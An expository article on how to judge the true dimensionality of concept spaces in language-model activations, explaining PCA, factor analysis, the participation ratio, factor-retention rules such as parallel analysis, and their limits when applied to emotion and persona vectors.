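# How to judge the true dimensionality of concept geometry in neural network activations

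## What does it mean to say that a concept space has two dimensions?

A concept space is the set of positions that a family of related concepts, such as emotions, personas or days of the week, takes up in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Its dimensionality is roughly how many independent quantities are needed to describe those positions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, often report that this number is small. Psychologists have worked on a similar question since the early twentieth century, trying to determine how many separate abilities, traits or feelings lie behind people's answers to tests, and much of the mathematics now in use comes from that work.

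In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed one vector for each of 171 emotion words from the internal states of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then plotted the vectors on the two axes along which they vary most. One axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the other separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. These axes resemble valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is), which many psychologists treat as the main dimensions of human emotion. But they account for only about 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors, leaving about 59% along other axes. Sofroniew and colleagues call valence and arousal the primary axes, which allows for many others. Saying that the space *is* two-dimensional is a stronger claim, and whether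 it is true depends on what counts as a dimension.

### Activations, concept vectors and steering

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model whose activations have 4,608 entries at each of 46 layers. We can treat each activation as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,608 axes, where distances and angles work as they do in ordinary geometry.

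A single activation reflects everything about a text at once, including its topic, grammar and style. To isolate one concept, researchers average and subtract. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over the stories, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the average across all the emotions:

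concept vector = mean activation for this emotion − mean activation across all emotions

Whatever the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction, appears in both terms and cancels. The team also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a different baseline. It takes the activation on a prompt asking the model to talk about a word and subtracts the mean for 100 unrelated nouns. Vectors measured from their own average must add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the rest, and 171 of them can fill at most 170 dimensions, however many axes the activation space has.

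Researchers also use concept vectors to intervene on a model. In steering, they add a vector to the model's activations while it runs and observe how the output changes. If h is the activation, v the concept vector and α a chosen strength, the model continues its computation from h + αv instead of h. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that early versions took v from the difference between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and that later ones averaged over many examples to get a more robust vector. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with their "blissful" vector at the mention of certain activities, the model preferred those activities more often; the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect. A plot of the vectors could not have established this because it shows only their positions.

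### Principal component analysis

The two axes of the emotion plot come from principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows the procedure. Suppose that a network's layer holds only two numbers, and that four emotions have the activations in the second column below.

| Emotion | Activation | After subtracting the mean (5, 2) | Position on component 1 | Position on component 2 |
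|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (8, 5) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| sad | (2, −1) | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| surprised | (6, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| sleepy | (4, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

The analyst first subtracts the mean to center the points at zero, then computes the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how much the two vary together. The average squared value is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both numbers, and the average product of the two is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The matrix therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

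PCA then finds the direction along which the points spread most, which here is the diagonal (1, 1), where happy and sad lie far apart. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), the same vector stretched by a factor of 9. That factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the points along the diagonal. The next component must be perpendicular to the diagonal, so it is (1, −1), and its eigenvalue is 1. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the explained variance, which is 90% for the first component and 10% for the second.

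The arithmetic is the same with 171 vectors. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that the first two components define the best flat picture of the data, the plane that preserves the most variance. Every cloud of points has such a plane, so a two-axis plot is no evidence that two dimensions suffice. The share of variance in the plane is more informative. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. A flat plot of the teeth loses very little because the first component (overall size) and the second (an aspect of shape) together hold over 95% of the variance, compared with 41% in the emotion plot.

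Researchers have not agreed on how much of the variance a few components must explain for a space to count as "low-dimensional". Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off and call it subjective. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to vectors for 275 character roles in three language models. They needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance, and they described the persona space as fairly low-dimensional.

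### Factor analysis

PCA summarises data. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for test scores, goes further and offers an explanation of them. If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry and algebra, a factor analyst supposes that some unobserved ability raises all three marks, and that each mark also depends on something peculiar to its own subject. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the model as

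x = Λξ + ε

where x is the list of observed measurements, ξ the shorter list of unobserved factors, Λ a table of loadings (how strongly each factor affects each measurement) and ε the part of each measurement that the factors do not account for.

In PCA, each component is a weighted sum of the measurements, while in the factor model each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, explain that factor analysis therefore separates the variance that measurements share from the variance unique to each, including random error, whereas PCA mixes the two. Unlike PCA, a factor model also makes predictions about the correlations that can turn out to be false.

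Their main example is a set of 63 imaginary metal boxes, which J. Scott Armstrong invented in 1967. Armstrong derived eleven measurements for each box, such as volume, weight and surface area, from five basic quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. A PCA with a standard rule for how many components to keep returned three components, which explained 90.7% of the variance. Density and cost per pound ended up on the same component. Armstrong took this as a warning against factor analysis. Preacher and MacCallum reply that Armstrong had not really done a factor analysis. They blame the use of PCA, a crude retention rule, and measurements such as volume, which is a product of the basic quantities, whereas the factor model requires a sum. On either reading, three components explained over 90% of the variance even though five quantities had generated the data.

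### Four meanings of "dimension"

The word therefore covers at least four quantities, and they can differ for the same set of points.

Linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to contain the points. Analysts measure it with PCA. Noise puts a little variance in almost every direction, so in practice they count the directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance.

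Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on a shape. Every point on a circle of radius 1 can be written as (cos θ, sin θ), so the angle θ is enough to locate it, and the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. A circle lies in a plane but not on a line, so its linear dimension is two. PCA on points spaced evenly around the circle gives two equal eigenvalues, each with 50% of the variance, and you can't tell from these that only one quantity is varying. If the circle buckles like a bent bicycle wheel, a third component appears, but the intrinsic dimension is still one. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe an example in mice. The activity of cells that track head direction forms a ring that twists through many dimensions, and the angle on the ring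 matches the animal's heading.

Curving a representation in this way may be useful to a language model because each layer takes its input from the previous one largely through weighted sums. Suppose a model stored valence as a position z between −1 and 1 on a straight line. A weighted sum could then recover z, but not how extreme the emotion is in either direction, which depends on z². If the model instead stored valence on a curve (z, z²), a weighted sum could recover both. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general argument for polynomials of any order, as a working hypothesis. On this view, the additional linear dimensions are useful even though they carry no additional variable. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) includes emotion among the concepts that could be analyzed this way, given a suitable model of emotion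 such as valence, arousal and dominance.

Factor analysis tries to estimate the number of underlying causes, which can exceed the number of large components, as in the example of the boxes. This number can also be impossible to recover from positions alone. If two causes always rise and fall together in the data, their effects lie along one line, and only an experiment or a different sample could separate them.

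The last quantity is the number of directions on which the model's later computation depends. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 2 of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance in activations after the third block of layers. It proposes that the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to it. PCA measures only the variance. In the steering experiments in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), pushing activations along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output by 0.12 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. Both results concern everything a model represents while reading ordinary text, so the leading axes of a family of emotion vectors may still affect the output. But the results do show that a large eigenvalue is not enough to infer that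 the model relies on a direction.

### The participation ratio

Researchers who want a single number in place of a cut-off often use the participation ratio. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the eigenvalues 5, 5, 0 and 0, the participation ratio is 10²/50 = 2, which matches the two directions that share the variance. For 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 10²/52, or about 1.9. The ratio is therefore nearly the same for points that lie exactly in a plane and points that fill four dimensions but stretch mostly along one. A related measure based on entropy, which *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares with the participation ratio, gives 2 and about 2.6, so the choice of formula can change which space ranks higher.

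Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain why the ratio is popular all the same: a tiny extra eigenvalue hardly changes it, whereas a strict count of non-zero eigenvalues jumps by one. They also show that small samples push it down. With P concepts and Q coordinates, the measured value follows approximately

1/PR(measured) = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

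so that with 171 concepts and 4,608 coordinates a true value of 50 would come out near 38. The formula assumes a random sample of concepts, which a hand-made word list is not.

We can bound the participation ratio of the emotion vectors from published figures. Hollowell found that the first three components in Gemma hold 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The ratio must therefore lie between about 6 and 10, no matter how the remaining 48% is divided among the smaller components. That is far fewer than the 4,608 dimensions of the activation space, but still several times more than two.

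### Rotation

Even when a plane captures a concept space well, finding the plane does not identify its axes. For example, an emotion plane can have axes for valence and arousal. Turning these axes by 45 degrees gives one that runs from excited to gloomy and another from tense to relaxed, but the plane stays the same. Either pair locates every emotion in the plane exactly, though a psychologist might build a different theory on each.

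In factor analysis, the model does not determine a unique set of factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlations among the measurements depend on the loadings Λ only through the product ΛΛᵀ. Replacing Λ with ΛR, where R is any rotation, leaves this product unchanged, since ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) explains that the rotated model therefore fits the data exactly as well, and that analysts usually choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to name. Peeters adds that the values of the factors remain uncertain even after the rotation is chosen, because p measurements cannot determine m common factors and p remainders at once. This uncertainty vanishes as the number of measurements grows without limit, which is encouraging for activations with thousands of coordinates, provided that they fit the factor model.

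PCA does not reliably solve the problem, because the axes of greatest variance depend on which concepts are in the list. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the list can rotate their axes substantially. In Gemma, the second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. Arousal lined up with the second component when Hollowell analysed all 171 emotions, but not when the analysis used only the 45 with human ratings. Valence stayed aligned with the first component, which is much larger.

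A meaningful axis can also be a mixture of several components. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component alone correlated at 0.89 with a model's own valence ratings of emotion words, but arousal reached a correlation of 0.87 only with a weighted mixture of components. Some of the arousal correlation may come from overfitting, because the regression used several predictors to fit just 27 emotion labels.

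### What depends on the answer

Suppose an engineer builds a monitor that reads a model's valence and arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so the monitor would give nearly the same readings for both, even if they led the model to behave differently. More generally, any change in the activation perpendicular to both axes leaves the readings unchanged. Steering with two vectors has the same limit, because adding any combination of them can move the activation only in directions in the plane they span.

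A tool can be useful even if it uses fewer axes than the space has. Lu and colleagues monitored their models along a single axis, which measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant character. Keeping activations within a normal range on that axis reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading the models' capabilities. However, at least four components were needed to explain 70% of the variance in the persona space, and the axis doesn't measure changes along the others.

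## How do psychologists decide how many factors to keep?

Psychologists must choose how many factors to keep before they can interpret them. If they keep too few, they lose a real factor or merge it with another, and if they keep too many, they include minor factors that rest on one or two variables, some of which appear only because two questions have similar wording. Braeken and van Assen (2017) point out in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* that there are dozens of procedures, called retention rules, for making this choice. Most of them use the eigenvalues of the principal components.

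Before calculating the eigenvalues, psychologists usually rescale every variable to have a variance of 1, so that a test with 100 marks does not outweigh a test with 10. The eigenvalues then add up to the number of variables. Preacher and MacCallum give the example of 24 mental tests that 145 pupils took. The first six of the 24 eigenvalues are 8.16, 2.07, 1.70, 1.52, 1.01 and 0.92. The rules differ in where they cut off this list.

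### The Kaiser rule and the scree test

The simplest rule, which psychologists attribute to Henry Kaiser, is to keep every component whose eigenvalue is above 1. After rescaling, each variable has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does. In 1954, Louis Guttman proved that if the factor model holds exactly in the whole population, there must be at least as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1. Kaiser's rule takes this minimum as the actual number. For the 24 tests, it gives five factors, the last with an eigenvalue of 1.01.

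Guttman's proof concerns the population, but psychologists only have samples. If the 24 tests had nothing in common, every eigenvalue would equal 1 in the population. In a sample of 145 pupils, however, some tests would correlate by chance, which would push about half of the eigenvalues above 1 and the rest below. An analyst using the Kaiser rule would report about a dozen factors where there are none. When Braeken and van Assen simulated unrelated variables, the rule gave more than two factors in every dataset with eight or more variables. The rule can also miss a weak factor, because such a factor may have an eigenvalue below 1.

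The rule remains popular because it is easy to apply and is the default in statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* uses the rule as a first step but notes that it keeps too many factors.

Raymond Cattell proposed a graphical alternative in 1966. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for where a steep descent becomes a gentle slope. Cattell named this slope after scree, the rubble at the foot of a cliff, and counted each eigenvalue before it as one factor. For the 24 tests, the curve drops by about 0.5 between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues and very little after that. Preacher and MacCallum therefore keep four factors, which they identify as verbal ability, numerical speed, spatial ability and memory. They add that several studies found the scree test right most of the time.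 But two people can see the bend in different places on the same plot, particularly when the curve has several small bends or none at all.

### Parallel analysis

In 1965, John Horn suggested replacing the fixed threshold of 1 with the eigenvalues that chance alone would produce in a dataset of the same size. Most specialists now recommend this method, called parallel analysis, over the two older rules.

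For example, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of problems for AI) as the tests. Krakauer wanted to know whether a single general factor explains why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as many psychologists believe of human intelligence. One analysis covers nine models' scores on six benchmarks. The first two components have eigenvalues of 3.73 and 1.49. The eigenvalues sum to 6, so these components account for 62% and 25% of the variance.

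Krakauer shuffled each column of the table separately to find out what eigenvalues chance would produce. Each benchmark kept its nine scores, but they were assigned to random models, so any remaining correlation between benchmarks was due to chance. Krakauer then calculated the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. This gave a range of chance values for the first eigenvalue and another for the second. Each real eigenvalue has to exceed the 95th percentile of its range for its factor to be kept.

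| Component | Real eigenvalue | 95th percentile of shuffled data | Kaiser rule | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.73 | 2.91 | keep | keep |
| Second | 1.49 | 1.92 | keep | drop |

The second component is not even a near miss. In 65% of the shuffled tables, the second eigenvalue was larger than 1.49.

The thresholds are this high because there are only nine models, and small samples produce large accidental correlations. On five benchmarks, Krakauer's threshold for the first eigenvalue is 2.06 with 19 models but 2.89 with seven. A real component can therefore fail the test because there are too few models to detect it, so Krakauer describes a second dimension of AI ability as suggestive and in need of more data. The second eigenvalue was 1.88 among the four models from after September 2024 with complete scores, but four models are too few for parallel analysis.

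Passing the test also doesn't identify the source of a correlation, because shuffling removes correlations from every source. For example, newer models score higher on nearly everything, which would produce a strong first component even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Krakauer checked this by subtracting the trend over time from the five-benchmark scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but the component still passed the test.

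Analysts run parallel analysis in different ways. Some generate random numbers instead of shuffling the real ones, and some compare each eigenvalue with the average of the chance values, which is a more lenient standard than the 95th percentile. In borderline cases, the result can depend on which random numbers are drawn. *Interindividual Differences in Cognitive Variability Are Ubiquitous and Distinct From Mean Performance* reports that the same analysis, run 100 times with different random seeds, gave four factors in 58 runs and three in the other 42. The researchers chose three, partly because they could not interpret the fourth, which explained only 3% of the variance.

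Correlated factors cause a more serious problem. Braeken and van Assen simulated 200 people answering 20 questions, five for each of four factors, with a correlation of 0.6 between factors. The first component captures most of what the factors share. By the formula in their paper, its eigenvalue should be a little over 5, and the next three should each be about 1.3. In random data of the same size, the first eigenvalue can reach 1.7, and the next few are only slightly smaller. Parallel analysis therefore found one factor instead of four.

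The fault comes from comparing every eigenvalue with those of data that have no factors. That standard is right for the first eigenvalue. But the eigenvalues have a fixed total, so a very large first one leaves less variance for the others than they would have in random data. The second eigenvalue should instead be compared with the second eigenvalue of data that have only one factor.

### Rules that allow for the earlier factors

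Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test, from 1976, starts by averaging the squared correlations between all pairs of variables. The analyst then subtracts the first component from every variable, averages the squared correlations among the remainders, and repeats both steps for each later component. The analyst keeps as many components as had been removed when the average was lowest.

The average falls at first because the early components contain variance that many variables share. It rises again later because subtracting a component also forces the remainders to correlate. This effect can be large, as the AI benchmarks show. The first component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so the remainders after subtracting it must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −1/4, whether or not specialised abilities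 exist. Krakauer found an average of −0.24 and reads it as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but correlations between individual pairs are better evidence, such as the +0.59 between two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science. Because subtraction forces remainders to correlate, Velicer's test can also stop too early when only a few variables measure each factor.

In the comparison data method, which Ruscio and Roche introduced in 2012, the analyst fits models with one factor, two factors and so on to the real data, and generates artificial datasets from each model. The analyst then checks how closely the eigenvalues of the artificial data match the real ones, and adds factors only while the match keeps improving. According to Braeken and van Assen, this method does considerably better than parallel analysis when factors correlate, but it takes a lot of computing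 and there is no theory for predicting when it will fail.

Their own proposal, the empirical Kaiser criterion, needs only a formula. With J variables and n people, the j-th eigenvalue must exceed

(1 + √(J/n))² × (J − sum of the earlier eigenvalues) / (J − j + 1)

and it must also exceed 1. The first part is approximately the largest eigenvalue that J unrelated variables would produce by chance, a result from random-matrix theory. The second is the average variance left for each remaining component. As the real factors use up variance, the threshold comes down.

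The fifth eigenvalue of the 24 mental tests is 1.01, below the formula's threshold of 1.04, so the criterion keeps four factors, as do the scree test and parallel analysis. The second eigenvalue of the six AI benchmarks is 1.49, just below its threshold of 1.50. The criterion therefore rejects the second component, but rounding could reverse that result, whereas ordinary parallel analysis rejected the component easily. In the simulation with four correlated factors, the criterion found all four. It typically errs by missing real but weak factors, because it requires an eigenvalue above 1 and theirs may not be that large.

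The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test, which André Achim published in 2017, repeats the logic of parallel analysis with a new baseline at each step. *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules* (Caron, 2025) describes the procedure. The analyst starts by comparing the first eigenvalue with those of data that contain no factors, as Horn did. If it passes, the analyst fits a one-factor model to the real data and simulates over a thousand datasets of the same size from that model. The second real eigenvalue must then exceed the 95th percentile of the simulated second eigenvalues. If it does, the analyst tests the third eigenvalue against data simulated from a two-factor model, and so on. The analyst stops at the first model that could plausibly have produced the next eigenvalue by chance. Because the 95th percentile is a strict threshold, the test sometimes stops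 before it reaches a weak factor.

Exploratory graph analysis uses a network instead of factors. Each variable is a point, and each link is the correlation between two variables after controlling for all the others. A penalty sets the small links to zero, and the number of clusters in the resulting network replaces the number of factors.

### How the rules perform in simulations

Nobody knows the true number of factors behind a real questionnaire. Methodologists therefore generate artificial data from a known number of factors and count how often each rule recovers that number.

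In an influential 1986 study, Zwick and Velicer found the Kaiser rule inaccurate and Velicer's test fairly accurate. Later studies have mostly agreed about the Kaiser rule. In *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors*, Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone (2013) varied the number of factors, the number of variables per factor, the sample size, and how much variance the variables shared. A second simulation also varied the correlations between factors. A version of parallel analysis based only on shared variance was the most consistently accurate method, and neither of two eigenvalue-above-one rules did well.

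Auerswald and Moshagen compared rules in 2019, and parallel analysis was among those they recommended. Caron reports that they found it worked better to compare eigenvalues with the average of the chance values than with the 95th percentile. Braeken and van Assen had used the 95th percentile, which is stricter, and this may partly explain why parallel analysis performed poorly in their study.

Caron ran the first broad comparison to include Achim's test. Every simulated dataset had 24 variables and one to eight underlying factors. Caron varied the loadings from 0.4 to 0.8, the correlation between factors from 0 to 0.3, and the sample size from 120 to 480. This made 360 combinations, with 1,000 datasets for each.

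When there were one or two factors, parallel analysis, Achim's test and the empirical Kaiser criterion gave the correct number close to 100% of the time. Two other methods were correct only about 80% of the time. A sequence of chi-square tests of whether the factor model fits tended to give too many factors. The Hull method, which is based on the point where extra factors stop improving the fit by much, tended to give too few.

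With six or eight factors, all the methods tended to undercount. Achim's test and parallel analysis came closest, but even they often failed when loadings were below 0.5 and the sample was smaller than 240. The empirical Kaiser criterion, which had been nearly perfect in the easy cases, was among the worst. These cases are difficult because the real factors are hard to distinguish from noise. For example, eight uncorrelated factors with three variables each and loadings of 0.4 have population eigenvalues of 1.32, but in a sample of 120 people, the largest eigenvalue from 24 unrelated variables is expected to be about 2.1.

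Caron ranks Achim's test first overall, but the ranking depends on the kind of data. Caron's simulations used continuous, normally distributed variables, whereas most questionnaires offer a few fixed answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) simulated such answers, and two methods that Caron had not tested did particularly well. One estimates the number of factors using Bayesian statistics, and the other picks the number that best predicts answers not used to fit the model. According to the paper, no technique has proved best under all conditions. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods on datasets with very many variables, which pose a further difficulty.

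These studies measure how well a rule recovers factors from data generated by a factor model. An analyst cannot use them to determine whether a particular dataset came from such a model. Caron observes that infinitely many correlation matrices have the same eigenvalues, and that most of them have no meaningful factors behind them. A rule based on eigenvalues will still return a number of factors for those matrices.

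### Tom Swift's metal boxes

The metal boxes in Armstrong's *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967) are a test of this kind. The correct answer is known (five basic quantities underlie the eleven measurements), and the data do not fit the factor model. Armstrong imagines an operations researcher named Tom Swift, who has to classify the boxes and has read nothing about geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift keeps only three components because he follows Kaiser's rule.

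The three components explain about 90% of the variance, and every measurement loads highly on exactly one of them, so the result looks respectable. Swift names the components compactness, intensity and shortness, and plans to use them to predict each box's cost. Armstrong says this would have set the field back, since the five basic quantities explain everything perfectly.

Swift then adds nine more properties, including hardness, melting point and boiling point, and gets five components that again explain almost 90% of the variance. He calls them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong objects that Swift had no theory in advance and so could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Swift could not judge the result by the high percentage of explained variance or by being able to name the components.

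Better retention rules correct some of the error. Preacher and MacCallum worked with a reconstruction of the original eleven measurements, for which the first five eigenvalues are 6.87, 1.98, 1.10, 0.53 and 0.31. The Kaiser rule again gives three factors, but the scree test and parallel analysis both give four. Preacher and MacCallum also allowed the factors to correlate, which Swift had not done. The four factors then corresponded to thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost, which is much closer to the truth than compactness and shortness. The empirical Kaiser criterion would have missed the fourth factor, because its eigenvalue is well below 1.

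But the right number of factors was five, and no retention rule could have found it. When Preacher and MacCallum tried a fifth factor, it had modest loadings on volume, weight and two measurements of area, which are all products of the basic quantities, and it did not separate cost from density. Only one measurement was specific to cost, and a factor needs at least two. The boxes also came in only nine metals, each with a single density and price, and the two rose together. With a different selection of metals, cost and density might have been separable.

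Armstrong makes a similar point about surface area and volume, which have a correlation of 0.969 in Swift's boxes. Swift could easily conclude that they are the same thing. A thin sheet of metal can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume, but Swift's collection happened to contain few such shapes.

Real studies at the time often had no better safeguards than Swift's. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) produced another set of easily interpreted factors and noted that a reliability check would have shown they were worthless. They then surveyed 46 recent papers from six journals and found that two-thirds gave no measure of reliability.

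### Is there a true number of factors?

Armstrong knew that the answer was five because he had invented the boxes. Some methodologists doubt that human abilities or values have a true number of factors. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that every factor model is an approximation. Answers to a questionnaire hardly ever depend on the factors in a strictly linear way, and the loadings are not exactly the same for everyone. A complete account of why people answer as they do might need more factors than there are questions, perhaps infinitely many. They quote Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly as saying that if the goal is to guess the true model, "the exercise is a failure at the outset".

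They propose asking instead which number is best for a given purpose, and they build on a framework that Cudeck and Henly set out in 1991. It divides the error of a fitted model into two parts:

overall error ≈ error of approximation + error of estimation

Adding factors reduces the error of approximation, which is how far the model would be from the truth even with unlimited data. It also increases the error of estimation, which comes from having only a sample, because the same data must determine more loadings. With 100 people, a real fourth factor might make predictions worse because its loadings are so uncertain, but with 3,000 people the loadings are precise enough for the factor to improve predictions. The best number of factors for prediction therefore grows with the sample size, even when the population stays the same.

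Preacher and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated populations. Each population had between one and five major factors and many minor ones that kept the model from fitting exactly. The researchers fitted models to one sample and tested them on a second sample from the same population. With 100 people, the number of factors that predicted best was usually close to the number of major factors. With larger samples, the best number was higher, sometimes substantially.

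Preacher and colleagues also analysed a questionnaire that Richard and Shirley Jessor had given to Colorado high school students in 1969. Its 30 questions are meant to measure three kinds of values: academic achievement, affection and independence. Preacher and colleagues fitted models to 212 students and kept another 213 for testing. They then compared four statistical criteria with the result of that test.

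| Criterion | What it rewards | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | fit to the data, with a heavy penalty for complexity | 3 |
| RMSEA, lower confidence limit | closeness to the population, judged leniently | 4 |
| RMSEA, best estimate | closeness to the population | 5 |
| Test on the other students | accurate prediction of new data | 7 |
| AIC | fit to the data, with a lighter penalty for complexity | 8 |

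Preacher and colleagues read the second row as support for three factors, although the value for three was 0.051, just above their limit of 0.05. They conclude that the criteria serve different purposes. They recommend the lower limit of the RMSEA for finding the model closest to the process behind the data, and the AIC for finding the model that will best predict new samples. If the two criteria lead to different models, they would choose the one that predicts better, as long as it fits acceptably and its factors make sense.

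The simulation studies seem to conflict with this argument, because a rule can only be scored as right or wrong if a true number of factors exists. In Caron's data, a few factors produce all the correlations and the rest is independent noise, so a larger sample brings a good rule closer to the correct answer. In real data, a larger sample may also lift minor factors above the threshold, so that the count keeps rising. The simulations are still informative, because a rule that finds factors in pure noise or misses strong ones is a poor guide whether or not a true number exists. Preacher and colleagues also needed a target for their own simulations and used the number of major factors, which they call "quasi-true".

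The difference matters in practice when samples are very large. *Principled distillation of UK Biobank phenotype data reveals underlying structure* reports a factor analysis of health and lifestyle data from 33,860 people in Britain. The scree plot suggested 30 to 50 factors, parallel analysis 177, and the Kaiser rule 253. With so many people in the sample, chance correlations are tiny, so even a very weak pattern can exceed them. The researchers wanted to describe the large-scale structure of the data, so they relied mainly on the bend in the scree plot. They also considered whether the model was stable and whether its factors were trivial.

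## Do the psychologists' rules work on neural network activations?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied parallel analysis to a language model's activations, though researchers have applied it to models' outputs. Kearns (2025) used it on benchmark scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used it on models' answers to psychological questionnaires. These data resemble a psychologist's, with models in place of people, but activations differ from them in ways that matter for every rule based on eigenvalues.

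### Few concepts and thousands of coordinates

A typical questionnaire study has hundreds of people (rows) and a few dozen questions (columns). A concept study has more columns than rows. Hollowell's table for Gemma has 171 rows, one for each emotion, and 4,608 columns, one for each coordinate of the activation.

A set of n centered vectors has at most n − 1 components, so 171 emotion vectors can fill at most 170 dimensions. Six components will always explain all the variance among vectors for the seven days of the week. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, only two models gave complete answers to one of the questionnaires, so the first component explained 100% of the variance, whatever the answers were.

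The columns also differ from questions because a psychologist writes each question to measure something, whereas a single coordinate of an activation need not mean anything by itself. Rotating the axes of the activation space would not change the distances between emotions or the PCA eigenvalues, but it could change the results of rules that rescale or shuffle each column separately.

Some coordinates are also far larger than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40. In models with such outliers, one or two components can explain 50–90% of the variance in the affected layers, while other models need hundreds of components. Psychologists would rescale every coordinate to a variance of 1 so that outliers no longer dominate. But rescaling activations also magnifies coordinates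 that hardly vary and changes the between-concept distances the analyst wanted to study.

### How much variance would patternless vectors have?

If the 171 emotion vectors were pure noise, equally strong in all 4,608 directions, their 170 components would each hold about 0.6% of the variance on average (1/170). The shares would vary because random vectors line up slightly by chance.

In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how unequal the shares would be in a large table. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, give their result for n rows and p columns, where each column has a variance of 1. The non-zero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². Dividing by the total variance, p, turns these limits into shares:

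lowest share ≈ (1/√n − 1/√p)²

highest share ≈ (1/√n + 1/√p)²

With 4,608 coordinates, the formulas give the following values.

| Number of vectors | Average share per component | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 171 | 0.59% | 0.38% | 0.83% |
| 448 | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.38% |

These values depend mostly on the number of concepts, because 1/√p is small when there are thousands of coordinates. In a questionnaire with 2,000 people and 20 questions, they would depend mostly on the number of questions, and each component would hold between 4% and 6% of the variance.

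The leading components of real emotion vectors explain far more variance than this baseline. In Claude, the first two explain 26% and 15%. In Gemma, the third explains 11.6%, about 14 times the highest share expected from noise. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the emotion vectors have some structure, but it doesn't justify stopping at two components.

It is also too easy to beat, because it assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions. If patternless vectors filled only d directions, we would replace p with d in the formulas. For 171 vectors, the highest share would be about 3% with 100 directions, 12% with 14 and 27% with five, though the formulas are only rough for such small numbers. A first component of 26% would be impressive if noise filled thousands of directions, but noise that filled only five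 could produce it.

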